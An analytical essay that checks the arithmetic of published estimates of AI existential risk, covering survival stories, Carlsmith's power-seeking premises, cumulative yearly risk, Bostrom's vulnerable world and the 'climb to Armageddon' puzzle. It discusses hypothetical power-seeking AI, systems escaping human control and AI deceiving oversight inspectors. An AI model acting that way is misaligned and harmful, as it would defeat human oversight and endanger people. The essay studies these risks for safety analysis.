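The preprint contains another slip in its range for a "hesitant pessimist", who puts each story's chance between 5 and 25 per cent. It gives the resulting probability of doom as 24 to 81 per cent. The upper figure is right, since 0.95 to the fourth power is 0.81. But 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.32, so the range should start at 32 per cent. Starting at 24 per cent would require a 30 per cent chance for each story.

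Cappelen and colleagues' second conclusion is that the probability of doom is significant, "say at least 5%". Suppose someone gives the two plateau stories together a chance of at most 80 per cent, which leaves at least a 20 per cent chance that extremely powerful AI will one day exist. To keep doom under 5 per cent, this person must be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight would save humanity, because a quarter of 20 per cent is 5 per cent. They call this a "quite strong" attitude for an optimist to have to take.

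The argument is weaker than it looks, because the 75 per cent is the combined chance that alignment or oversight succeeds. Someone who gives alignment even odds, and gives oversight even odds if alignment fails, already reaches it. If all four stories are equally likely to succeed when their turn comes, a chance of 53 per cent each, barely better than even, brings the probability of doom below the 5 per cent threshold, and 69 per cent each brings it below 1 per cent. Doom looks likely because of the case against the individual stories. A reader who is persuaded by it, and gives each story 30 per cent, gets a probability of doom of 24 per cent. For a reader who isn't persuaded, the arithmetic adds little except to rule out the strong optimist's complacency. To get down to one in ten thousand, a person has to be 90 per cent sure that each story will succeed in its turn, including the last,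 after the other three have failed.

### A story that was missing

Dung proposed the multipolar outcome as part of a more general objection to the calculation, and Cappelen and colleagues accepted it as an addition to their list. In this outcome, many AI systems have superhuman abilities and keep growing more powerful, so there is no plateau. Many have goals that conflict with humanity's, so alignment has failed, and some have escaped human control completely, so there is no oversight in the normal sense. Humanity survives anyway, because any system that tried to take over would face others of similar strength.

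Cappelen and colleagues originally classified such futures as a limiting case of oversight. Dung replies that their arguments against oversight do not obviously apply to them. If there are enough of these systems and they coordinate poorly, perhaps no single one could destroy humanity, and people could be about as safe as under a plateau. Something similar may explain why no human has yet caused an existential catastrophe. No individual is capable of it, and people who would like to kill or permanently subjugate everyone else find it hard to organise.

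Dung argues that adding a fifth item, "humanity survives in some other way", or broadening the existing four to cover everything would make the list exhaustive without improving the estimate. A scenario affects the estimate only if the person making it has thought of that scenario. If someone puts oversight at 10 per cent with only human inspectors in mind, the figure is too low for a category that also includes balances of power between machines. A catch-all item doesn't help either, because nobody can judge the probability of a collection of scenarios without any idea of what it contains.

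Dung concludes that the survival-story method tends to overestimate the risk, and so gives an upper bound on the probability of doom. The traditional method, which lists the steps that lead to catastrophe, tends to underestimate it, because any such argument covers only some of the ways AI could destroy humanity. It therefore gives a lower bound. Dung recommends using both. Each method can then serve as a check on the other, because if the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Using both also means that neither needs an exhaustive list, so researchers can examine many concrete scenarios, which are easier to judge than broad categories.

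### A party and a bargain

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree "in principle" that they have calculated an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare their method to estimating the chance that a friend will come to a party. The host lists the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and estimates the chance of each. The host might have missed a reason, so the result is strictly an upper bound on the chance that the friend comes. In practice the method works well, because it would be strange for the friend to stay away for a reason that isn't on the list.

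The comparison assumes a kind of knowledge that we lack about AI. Hosts know why guests stay away because they have seen many guests do so, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI. The first round of published criticism also produced a plausible addition to the list, which is some evidence that the list was less complete than the host's.

We can estimate how much missing survival stories matter without knowing what they are. Let r be the chance that something else would save humanity if all four stories failed. The corrected probability of doom is the old one multiplied by (1 − r). If r is 20 per cent, the moderate optimist's figure falls from 6.25 to 5 per cent and the pessimist's from 65.6 to 52.5 per cent. To bring the pessimist's figure down to 5 per cent, r would have to be 92 per cent. So Cappelen and colleagues are right that unknown survival stories give no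 obvious support to strong optimism. Someone who accepts the pessimist's numbers needs a reason to think something else is likely to save humanity, beyond the possibility that the list is incomplete.

A pandemic or some other disaster could end civilisation before AI could, which also complicates the count. Cappelen and colleagues suggest removing such futures from the survival stories and reducing the overall probability of destruction by the probability that something other than AI destroys humanity. Over thousands of years, this correction could be large.

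They offer a simple model of why a multipolar outcome, with many powerful AI systems, might be safer than one dominated by a single system. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligent system has a 30 per cent chance of being aligned. If a single system dominates the world, humanity has a 30 per cent chance of surviving. If there are many systems, roughly 30 per cent of them will be aligned. If the systems bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones will end up with about 30 per cent of all resources, and humanity will survive on that share. Anyone averse to risk will prefer a certain 30 per cent of the resources to a 30 per cent chance of getting everything.

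Cappelen and colleagues then list three reasons to distrust the model. The systems might fight, in which case humanity's chance of survival and its expected share could both be much lower. It might be easy for misaligned systems to kill people even while aligned ones try to protect them. And there may be an "alignment tax", where making a system safe also makes it less capable, so the aligned systems would bargain from a weaker position. Cappelen and colleagues end up undecided about which kind of future is safer.

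The model also assumes that whether one system is aligned is independent of whether the others are. If the leading developers all use similar training methods, a flaw in those methods would affect every system at once. A 30 per cent chance of alignment would then mean a 30 per cent chance that all the systems are aligned and a 70 per cent chance that none are, so having many systems would not spread the risk. The model also gives humanity no share of the bargain when no system is aligned, so it does not cover the hardest version of Dung's scenario, in which every system is misaligned and humanity survives only because the systems keep one another in check.

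### Six steps to catastrophe

The best-known estimate of the traditional kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The argument has six premises about the world by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people (65 per cent).
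2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use (40 per cent).
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
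6. This is an existential catastrophe, which for Carlsmith means a drastic loss in the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach (95 per cent).

The product is about 5 per cent. Much of the hope is that the fifth premise is false, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and people might react in time to a disaster on that scale. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. A belief in faster progress could not alone explain the increase, because even if the first two premises were certain, the original figures for the other four would give only 9.9 per cent. Carlsmith must also have become more worried about a later step or about catastrophes outside the argument.

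Carlsmith's calculation and the survival-story calculation have the same form, because the falsity of any of Carlsmith's premises is a way for humanity to survive. Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument this way, with a 35 per cent chance that the systems are not feasible, then a 20 per cent chance that the incentives are missing, and so on. However, the two products are bounds in opposite directions. Carlsmith's premises are jointly sufficient for catastrophe but not necessary. Somebody might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and the result could be just as bad. Carlsmith therefore calls the estimate a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The survival-story product is an upper bound, because all four stories must fail for doom to occur, but humanity might still survive in some other way if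 they do.

These bounds hold only if the probabilities are right. Leaving out a survival story can only make the calculated risk too high, but misjudging a listed story can make it too high or too low. If the moderate optimist gives each of the four stories 50 per cent when the right figure is 30, the calculated upper bound is 6.25 per cent, but the stories leave a 24 per cent chance of doom. Carlsmith's lower bound could likewise be too high. If the right figure for the third premise were 10 per cent instead of 40, the product would fall to 1.3 per cent. The two methods together therefore allow for forgotten scenarios, but they may not enclose the true risk if the listed ones are misjudged.

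Dung's check for conflicts is still useful for finding mistakes, since a lower bound can't be above an upper bound, but passing the check doesn't show that the bounds are correct. The strong optimist's 0.01 per cent and Carlsmith's 5 per cent appear to conflict in this way. The difference in period does not remove the conflict, because a catastrophe before 2070 is also one within the next few thousand years. The difference in definition might, because the two estimates can be compared this way only if they are about the same event. If AI ruled the world but left people a good deal of freedom in private life, Carlsmith would probably count that as a catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues would count it as survival.

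### Do the layers depend on one another?

Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that the calculation makes doom look too unlikely. In the original Swiss cheese model, the layers of protection work independently. During the Covid pandemic, governments closed borders, households limited their outings and individuals washed their hands, and each measure could work without the others. Grossi points out that the layers of protection against AI depend more on one another. If AI becomes very powerful, the best tool for supervising it will probably be AI, and that tool is useless if nobody knows how to align it, so a failure of alignment also causes part of oversight to fail.

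Grossi quantifies this starting from the moderate optimist, whose four even chances give a 6.25 per cent probability of doom. Suppose that half of the chance of successful oversight comes from methods that rely on aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, only the other half remains, so the chance of oversight falls from 50 to 25 per cent and the probability of doom rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375 per cent. Grossi calls this roughly a 33 per cent increase, but that is the added risk as a share of the new figure, and the increase over the original figure is 50 per cent. A ban can also serve as a crude method of oversight. If successful oversight is equally likely to rely on aligned AI, on a ban, or on neither, the chance of oversight drops to 17 per cent once alignment and the ban have both failed, and the probability of doom rises to 10.4 per cent.

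The moderate optimist's 50 per cent was already the chance that oversight works given that alignment has failed. Someone who arrived at that figure properly has already excluded every method that needs aligned AI, so halving it again counts the same failure twice. Grossi acknowledges that the formula is conditional, but defends the adjustment as what a person in complete ignorance should do after noticing that oversight has two parts.

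That defence rests on the principle of indifference, the rule that people with no reason to favour one possibility over another should treat them as equally likely. Grossi admits that the principle is controversial, and here it leads to a contradiction. Grossi assumes that oversight by AI works if and only if alignment succeeds. Since alignment has a 50 per cent chance, so does oversight by AI. But if oversight by AI also makes up half of all successful oversight, the total chance of oversight must be 100 per cent, and doom is impossible. The figures of 9.375 and 10.4 per cent are therefore better read as a warning than as a correction to the original calculation. Anyone who gave oversight a 50 per cent chance without first imagining a world in which alignment had failed may need to reconsider that estimate.

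Cappelen and colleagues give some reasons to take the warning seriously. They say that several of the difficulties they describe affect both alignment and oversight, and that AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder to control.

Grossi's remarks about failed bans also suggest that trying to ban AI could make oversight less likely to work. If an accident frightens people into trying to stop AI research, the research loses its funding, and a powerful system appears anyway, mostly by improving itself, then safety researchers will be further behind than if nobody had attempted a ban. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where the reaction to accidents may have slowed the development of safer reactors and left the old ones running. An AI that learned from the records that humanity had tried to prevent its existence might also regard people as a threat.

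A single probability for "the ban fails" covers both a ban that nobody tried and one that collapsed, and the difference can matter for policy. Suppose there is no technical plateau and alignment has a 50 per cent chance of success. If nobody attempts a ban, oversight works 40 per cent of the time, so the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. Now suppose that an attempted ban has a 20 per cent chance of success but, if it fails, cuts the chance of oversight working to 20 per cent. The probability of doom is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 32 per cent, slightly higher than without the attempt. If failure did less damage to oversight, the attempt could lower the probability instead. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the probability of doom given a strategy may be more relevant to choosing a strategy than the overall probability.

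Grossi also considers the catch-all, "other survival stories". If it has a 50 per cent chance, the moderate optimist's probability of doom halves from 6.25 to 3.125 per cent. If it instead contains four stories, each with an even chance if the others fail, all four fail only one time in sixteen, and the probability of doom drops to 0.39 per cent. Because the answer depends so heavily on what the catch-all contains, Grossi doubts that anyone can give even a range for the probability of doom without assuming a value for the catch-all.

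That conclusion is too strong. Anyone who trusts the other four numbers can still place the probability of doom between zero and 6.25 per cent, Dung's upper bound, whatever the catch-all contains. The example does show that "50 per cent, because I have no idea" is not a stable estimate, since a person who splits the unknown into four parts and gives each an even chance becomes much more optimistic without learning anything about the world.

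### Multiplying many numbers

Both calculations are open to a general suspicion about multiplying long chains of probabilities. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, which comes to less than 2 per cent overall. Trump passed the first four. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, points out that on Silver's reasoning Trump's chance of passing the last two should still have been only 25 per cent. The low initial forecast may have been defensible, since the nomination surprised many people. The more likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four hard stages would still have at best a 50 per cent chance at each of the last two.

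Yudkowsky named the supposed fallacy. His first complaint, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people fail to use conditional probabilities. They imagine the later stages as they look from today, instead of asking what the world must be like if the earlier stages had turned out as assumed. This complaint is about how people choose the numbers and gives no reason to doubt the rule for multiplying them.

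Carlsmith discusses this problem and also people's reluctance to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent can't get more than 53 per cent from six premises, however strong the evidence for each. The survival-story method has the same bias, because each story's failure is a premise in the argument for doom, so lengthening either list tends to make AI look safer. The pessimist in the table gives each story only 10 per cent and arrives at a 65.6 per cent probability of doom. If the list had ten stories and the pessimist still felt obliged to give each 10 per cent, that probability would fall to 35 per cent.

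Adding up the probabilities of separate routes to doom, as Dung suggests for the traditional method, has the opposite effect. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that slightly overestimating many routes produces a very large total. If each of twenty routes has a true probability of 1 per cent and a forecaster gives each 3 per cent, the total is 60 per cent instead of 20. Dung would adjust the figures for overlap between routes, but that does not correct for overestimating each one, so the total is no longer a safe lower bound.

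Carlsmith tries to guard against such effects by restating the argument with three premises instead of six, and in terms of survival instead of catastrophe. Every version implies about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is weak reassurance, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to make the versions agree. Using fewer premises isn't automatically better, because a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong.

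### When the numbers are uncertain

People who write down "40 per cent" rarely mean exactly 40. When Carlsmith replaced the six numbers with low and high alternatives, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on which considerations came to mind. One response is to treat each input as a range, draw a random value from each, multiply the values, and repeat many times. This produces a spread of results, which can look surprisingly reassuring.

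For example, suppose someone cannot decide between the strong optimist's 90 per cent and the pessimist's 10 per cent for each survival story, and thinks the two figures equally likely to be right. If the doubts about the four stories are unrelated, there are sixteen equally likely combinations. The probability of doom is below 1 per cent in eleven of them, 7.3 per cent in four, and 65.6 per cent in the last, where the pessimist is right about every story. The median is 0.8 per cent, but the average is 6.25 per cent, the same figure the moderate optimist gets by giving each story an even chance. The probability of doom is small if even one story is likely to be true, and close to 1 only if all four are very unlikely, so most combinations carry little risk and a few account for most of the average.

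This person can truthfully say that the risk is probably below 1 per cent, but should not act as if it were 0.8 per cent. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, or which bets to accept, should use the average, because the rare dangerous combinations are the ones in which humanity dies. The spread shows how valuable it would be to find out which kind of world we live in.

The result also depends on the doubts being unrelated, and often they aren't. Whoever is right about how hard AI is to control may be right about both alignment and oversight. In the extreme case, either the strong optimist or the pessimist is right about all four stories. The average chance that all four fail is then 32.8 per cent, more than five times as high, although each story taken alone still has a 50 per cent chance. The formula gives the same answer if applied correctly. Once the technical plateau has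 failed, the pessimist is much more likely to be right, so the chance of a ban should drop from 50 to 18 per cent. If the ban fails too, alignment gets 11 per cent, and if alignment also fails, oversight gets 10. Silver's mistake about Trump was to leave out this kind of adjustment, which here changes the answer far more than adding a forgotten fifth story would.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

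Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with a kind of uncertainty that no adjustment of the inputs can capture. A report which concludes that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion has only shown that this is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and S the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | S) × P(S) + P(X | not S) × P(not S).

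Suppose the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. So if the catastrophe did occur, the report's argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

Ord and colleagues developed the formula for very small risks, such as the danger that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. They note that it makes little difference to moderate estimates, where it might turn 10 per cent into 10.001. That is true when the chance of a flaw is tiny, but an argument about AI over the next few thousand years is much less secure than a calculation in physics, so the correction can be larger. It matters most for very low estimates, which are hard to sustain unless the argument behind them is almost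 certainly sound. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the survival-story calculation is seriously flawed, and a 5 per cent chance of doom if it is, the strong optimist's figure in the table rises about fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.51 per cent. The moderate optimist's figure falls slightly, from 6.25 to 6.1 per cent, and the pessimist's falls from 65.6 to 59.5 per cent.

The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate, for much the same reason that the probability of a catch-all is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues divide the chance of a flaw into three parts to make it easier to estimate. The background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain an error. They argue that calculation errors are common even when the stakes are high. Hospital staff give the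 wrong dose roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the times they administer a drug, and one check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11 per cent of the statistical results.

The literature on survival stories fits this pattern. One paper has 24 per cent where it should have 32, and another has 33 where it should have 50. Neither slip affects the argument. The model is a bigger problem. It assumes four safeguards that each either work or fail, but a short exchange with critics added a fifth and showed how attempting one safeguard could damage another.

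Ord and colleagues suggest supporting an imperfect argument with a second one. If the second reaches a similar conclusion and its flaws are independent of the first's, the chance that both are wrong is smaller than the chance that either one is. This is another reason to follow Dung's advice and estimate the risk in two ways, by multiplying out the survival stories and by multiplying out the steps to catastrophe. But the two estimates would have to be independent, and a person who makes both is likely to rely on the same hunches for each.

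## Arguments that small risks add up over time

The calculations so far use a single probability of catastrophe for a period of decades or millennia. Estimating the risk in each year and combining the years leads to another trilemma. Either people stop developing dangerous technology, or the yearly risk falls fast enough, or catastrophe becomes nearly certain. This is a challenge for anyone who expects development to continue and always carry some danger, but takes comfort from how small the danger is in any one year.

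### How yearly risks combine

Let p₁ be the probability of catastrophe in the first year, p₂ the probability in the second year if humanity has survived the first, and so on. The probability of surviving n years is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ).

If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent every year, the chance of surviving 3,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. A yearly risk that many people would ignore therefore adds up to about a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe over roughly the period that Cappelen and colleagues consider.

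Humanity can have a chance of surviving forever only if the yearly risks of catastrophe have a finite sum. The chance of surviving a year with risk p is 1 − p, which is never greater than e^(−p), so the chance of surviving every year is at most e^(−sum of the risks). This shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some year add up to less than one half, so the chance of catastrophe after that year is also less than one half. Humanity then has some chance of surviving forever, provided that no earlier year was certain to be fatal.

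If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by 2 per cent of its value each year, the yearly risks add up to 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5, and the chance of surviving for ever is about e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. The risk starts ten times higher than in the previous example, but humanity is far more likely to survive because the risk keeps falling.

The risk of catastrophe can fall every year while the sum of the yearly risks still grows without limit. This happens if the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, and catastrophe is then certain to come eventually. But the chance of surviving the first 3,000 years is still 92 per cent, and it falls to one half only after about 7 × 10²⁹ years, long after the last stars have burned out. Conversely, a finite sum can be large. A risk that starts at 10 per cent and shrinks by 2 per cent a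 year leaves only a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving for ever. For someone who cares about the next few thousand years, the size of the sum over that period therefore matters more than whether the sum over all time is finite.

"Surviving for ever" also refers only to surviving disasters that people cause. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, is below one in 870,000 a year. The cumulative risk is negligible over 3,000 years, but it keeps growing indefinitely.

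The trilemma's three options cover every case, because the sum of the yearly risks is either finite or infinite, and ending all dangerous development is one way to make it finite. The disputed assumptions are about the yearly risks, including whether they can keep falling and whether this year's risk is a good guide to the risk in a thousand years.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) describes a similar problem in terms of inventions instead of years. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

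Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from circulation, and somebody would have been willing to destroy a city. In fact a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but physicists established this only after Szilard had the idea.

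The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot monitor people closely enough to reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
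- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or global GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is much less severe than existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity were almost certain to survive.

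A black ball could be a weapon that anyone can use, but it could also be a military technology that gives a great advantage to whichever superpower strikes first. It could be a profitable activity that does a little damage each time and ruins the world when billions of people do it, or an experiment with a hidden danger that even careful, well-coordinated scientists overlook.

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. One is to restrict technology, but stopping invention everywhere is hardly realistic, and he would count permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. Another is to change people's motives, which could help if only a few states had the dangerous technology, but not if a single person could kill billions. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce that kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

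The other two are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and software alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. If it cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global GDP. This surveillance would not stop states from attacking one another, so Bostrom thinks some dangers would also require global governance. He acknowledges that the surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that people with a bad ideology might take permanent control of a world government.

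If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, humanity must halt technology, accept far stronger governance or face probable devastation. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also accepts that people can close a vulnerability by developing an affordable defence, so he recommends delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones to minimise the time between a weapon and its defence. If the defence always came first, humanity could avoid all three options.

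The danger grows if more people acquire the means to destroy civilisation. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a world in which every actor able to end civilisation has the same small chance of doing so each year. If a constant number of actors would give civilisation an even chance of lasting 600 years, increasing that number by 1 per cent a year cuts the 600 years to about 190.

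### What survival would teach people

The urn also shows why it can be a mistake to compound the same risk year after year. Nobody knows whether it contains a black ball, but the answer is fixed. If it contains none, humanity can safely keep drawing forever.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent and that it is zero. Their average estimate is 0.1 per cent, which over 3,000 years seemed to leave a 5 per cent chance of survival. But if the risk is zero, humanity is certain to survive, so the overall chance can never fall below 50 per cent. The formula also gives this answer if each year's risk takes into account that humanity has survived so far. After a thousand years without a catastrophe, this person should put the chance that the world is dangerous at 12 per cent and the yearly risk at 0.024 per cent, even though nobody has made the world safer.

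The claim that small risks lead to near certainty therefore depends on an unstated premise of independence, that it is reasonable to expect much the same risk next year however long humanity has already survived. This is plausible if the main danger is bad luck with a well-understood technology, such as a false alarm in a nuclear command system. It is less plausible if the main uncertainty is whether the technology is dangerous at all. However, safe experience with one generation of AI may reveal little about the next, just as the balls already drawn from the urn may reveal little about those at the bottom.

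### Why oversight would have to be nearly perfect

The accumulation of risk is central to the case that Cappelen and colleagues make against oversight, the survival story in which people detect and disable dangerous AI. For humanity to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving 3,000 years, the average risk must be no more than about one in 28,000 a year. If a thousand separate AI systems could each cause the catastrophe independently, each would have to be a thousand times safer still. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that oversight can be so reliable:

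- Bottlenecks: every safety technique depends at some point on a fallible person or device.
- The perfection barrier: near-perfect safety is hard to maintain while AI keeps gaining abilities that old techniques may not control.
- Equilibrium fluctuation: AI may help to make AI safer, but danger and safety will not advance at exactly the same rate. New abilities will sometimes appear before anyone can control them, and over a long enough time these dangerous intervals add up.

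Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, develop the same three ideas and add an analogy with darts. If the bullseye covers a tenth of the board, hitting it can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting its innermost tenth can be more than ten times as hard again. They argue that safety requires this kind of precision, but that a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random.

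The argument from bottlenecks assumes a lower limit on risk. If the yearly risk can never fall below some fixed level above zero, the sum of the risks has no limit, and catastrophe is certain in the long run. But a limit on the reliability of each part does not imply a limit on the reliability of the whole. If each inspector misses one dangerous system in a hundred and their mistakes are unrelated, two inspectors will both miss the same system only one time in ten thousand, and three only one time in a million. Their mistakes may well be related, though, because an AI that can deceive one inspector can probably deceive another with the same training and tools.

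Fluctuations add up to a large risk only if they stay dangerous. Suppose a new ability catches people unprepared once a century, and each time there is a 5 per cent chance that it destroys humanity. After thirty such episodes, the chance of survival is 21 per cent. But if each episode is half as dangerous as the one before, the chance of surviving any number of them is at least about 90 per cent. The argument shows that occasional lapses matter, but not that they will stay as dangerous for thousands of years.

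In the original paper, Cappelen and colleagues say that small risks tend to accumulate if they are "not perfectly correlated". This condition is too weak to make catastrophe nearly certain. In the example where the yearly risk may be 0.2 per cent or zero, the outcomes in different years are far from perfectly correlated, yet humanity still has at least an even chance of surviving.

### A climb to Armageddon

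Some of the same philosophers draw a stranger conclusion from the unreliability of safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne subtitle their paper *A Climb to Armageddon?*, after the story of a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so a person who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. The argument about AI has the same structure:

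1. A safety failure will occur, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. If we introduce safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we should not introduce safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not grow more dangerous over time. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present it as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe. They ask which premise their opponents would give up.

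Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, and the three difficulties with oversight are meant to answer them. Mitigators accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne respond that nets can fail too, and that some harms, such as deaths, cannot be undone. Holists look beyond the first failure. They may think that people will learn from it, that the benefits of AI will outweigh the eventual disaster, or that the disaster will come whatever anyone does, so we may as well prevent smaller harms on the way.

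A safety measure that usually works can still increase the expected number of deaths if it prevents an early failure but risks a much larger one later. Suppose the early failure would kill 10,000 people and the late one a million. The measure then reduces expected deaths only if the chance of the late failure is below 1 per cent.

But this comparison assumes that the early failure would prevent the late one. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, whereas AI developers who have an accident keep their chips, their data and most of what they know, and can resume close to where they left off. If they do, the late failure happens anyway, and 10,000 people die for nothing because the safety measure was withheld. The argument therefore depends on people responding to a small disaster by halting AI or making it much less dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a similar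 case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. They agree that we should save it, even though the first attack will then be on the town. They reply that AI is less clear-cut, because a destroyed village might prompt the town to protect itself, and because safer AI might attract more funding and bring the final disaster closer. Both are possible, but the argument then depends on a forecast of how people will react, rather than on the certainty of failure.

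Even if a catastrophe is inevitable, safety measures that postpone it from 2040 to 2940 would let dozens of generations live in the meantime. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that a powerful AI could make those lives horrible as easily as it could make them good, and that betting on the benefits is dangerous. Uncertainty about whether the extra centuries would be good or bad is a reason to hesitate about safety measures, but not by itself a reason to oppose them.

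### A temporary period of high risk

Many people who worry about existential catastrophe also believe that humanity could have a very long future. These beliefs are consistent only if the present danger is temporary. Toby Ord defends this view, usually called the "time of perils", as Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit did before him. It holds that people have gained the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it, and that if they survive the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

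The philosopher David Thorstad asks why anyone should expect the risk to fall. A high risk makes it seem urgent to protect humanity, but if the risk stays high, there is not much future to protect. At a constant 0.1 per cent a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years. Removing this year's risk would have a 0.1 per cent chance of saving those 1,000 years, an average gain of one year. At 1 per cent a year, the average gain is still one year, because the reduction in risk is ten times larger but the future it protects is ten times shorter. Anyone who claims that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable therefore needs a reason to believe that the risk will later fall a long way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have mostly asserted this without much defence.

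One argument for why the risk could eventually fall is that people give up more consumption for safety as they grow richer. Poor people have urgent uses for extra income, so they accept dangerous technology if it makes them richer. As their income grows, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. On this argument, the risk rises at first and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

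In their model, technology A grows at a constant rate, and a planner chooses a fraction x of the consumption that it makes possible. People consume Ax and sacrifice the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning dangerous processes. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α x^β, so it rises with technology and falls as people sacrifice more. Whether humanity can survive in the long run depends on a number γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

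- If γ is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level and catastrophe is certain in the end.
- If γ equals 1, the risk falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is too slow.
- If γ is above 1, the risk eventually falls exponentially, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ at 1.5, which they consider a central estimate in economics. They set today's risk at about 0.1 per cent a year, which would give a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe over 3,000 years if it stayed constant. In the simulation, the risk rises for about another 25 years and then declines, in the long run by about 0.4 per cent of its value each year. Even with this slow decline, humanity has a 65 per cent chance of never destroying itself.

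In an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020, the risk depended on consumption. According to a summary of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers this the best argument for a time of perils, but objects that the most worrying risks probably come from technology rather than consumption. In the newer model, technology raises the risk directly, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the objection.

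The newer model gives only a partial answer. It shows that rich people would want to spend money on safety, but it assumes that β is greater than α, which means that people could always reduce the risk by keeping their consumption constant and devoting all further growth to safety. If this assumption is false, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. The arguments about bottlenecks and perfection are reasons to think that it might be false for AI, where each new ability could cost more to control than it adds to the economy.

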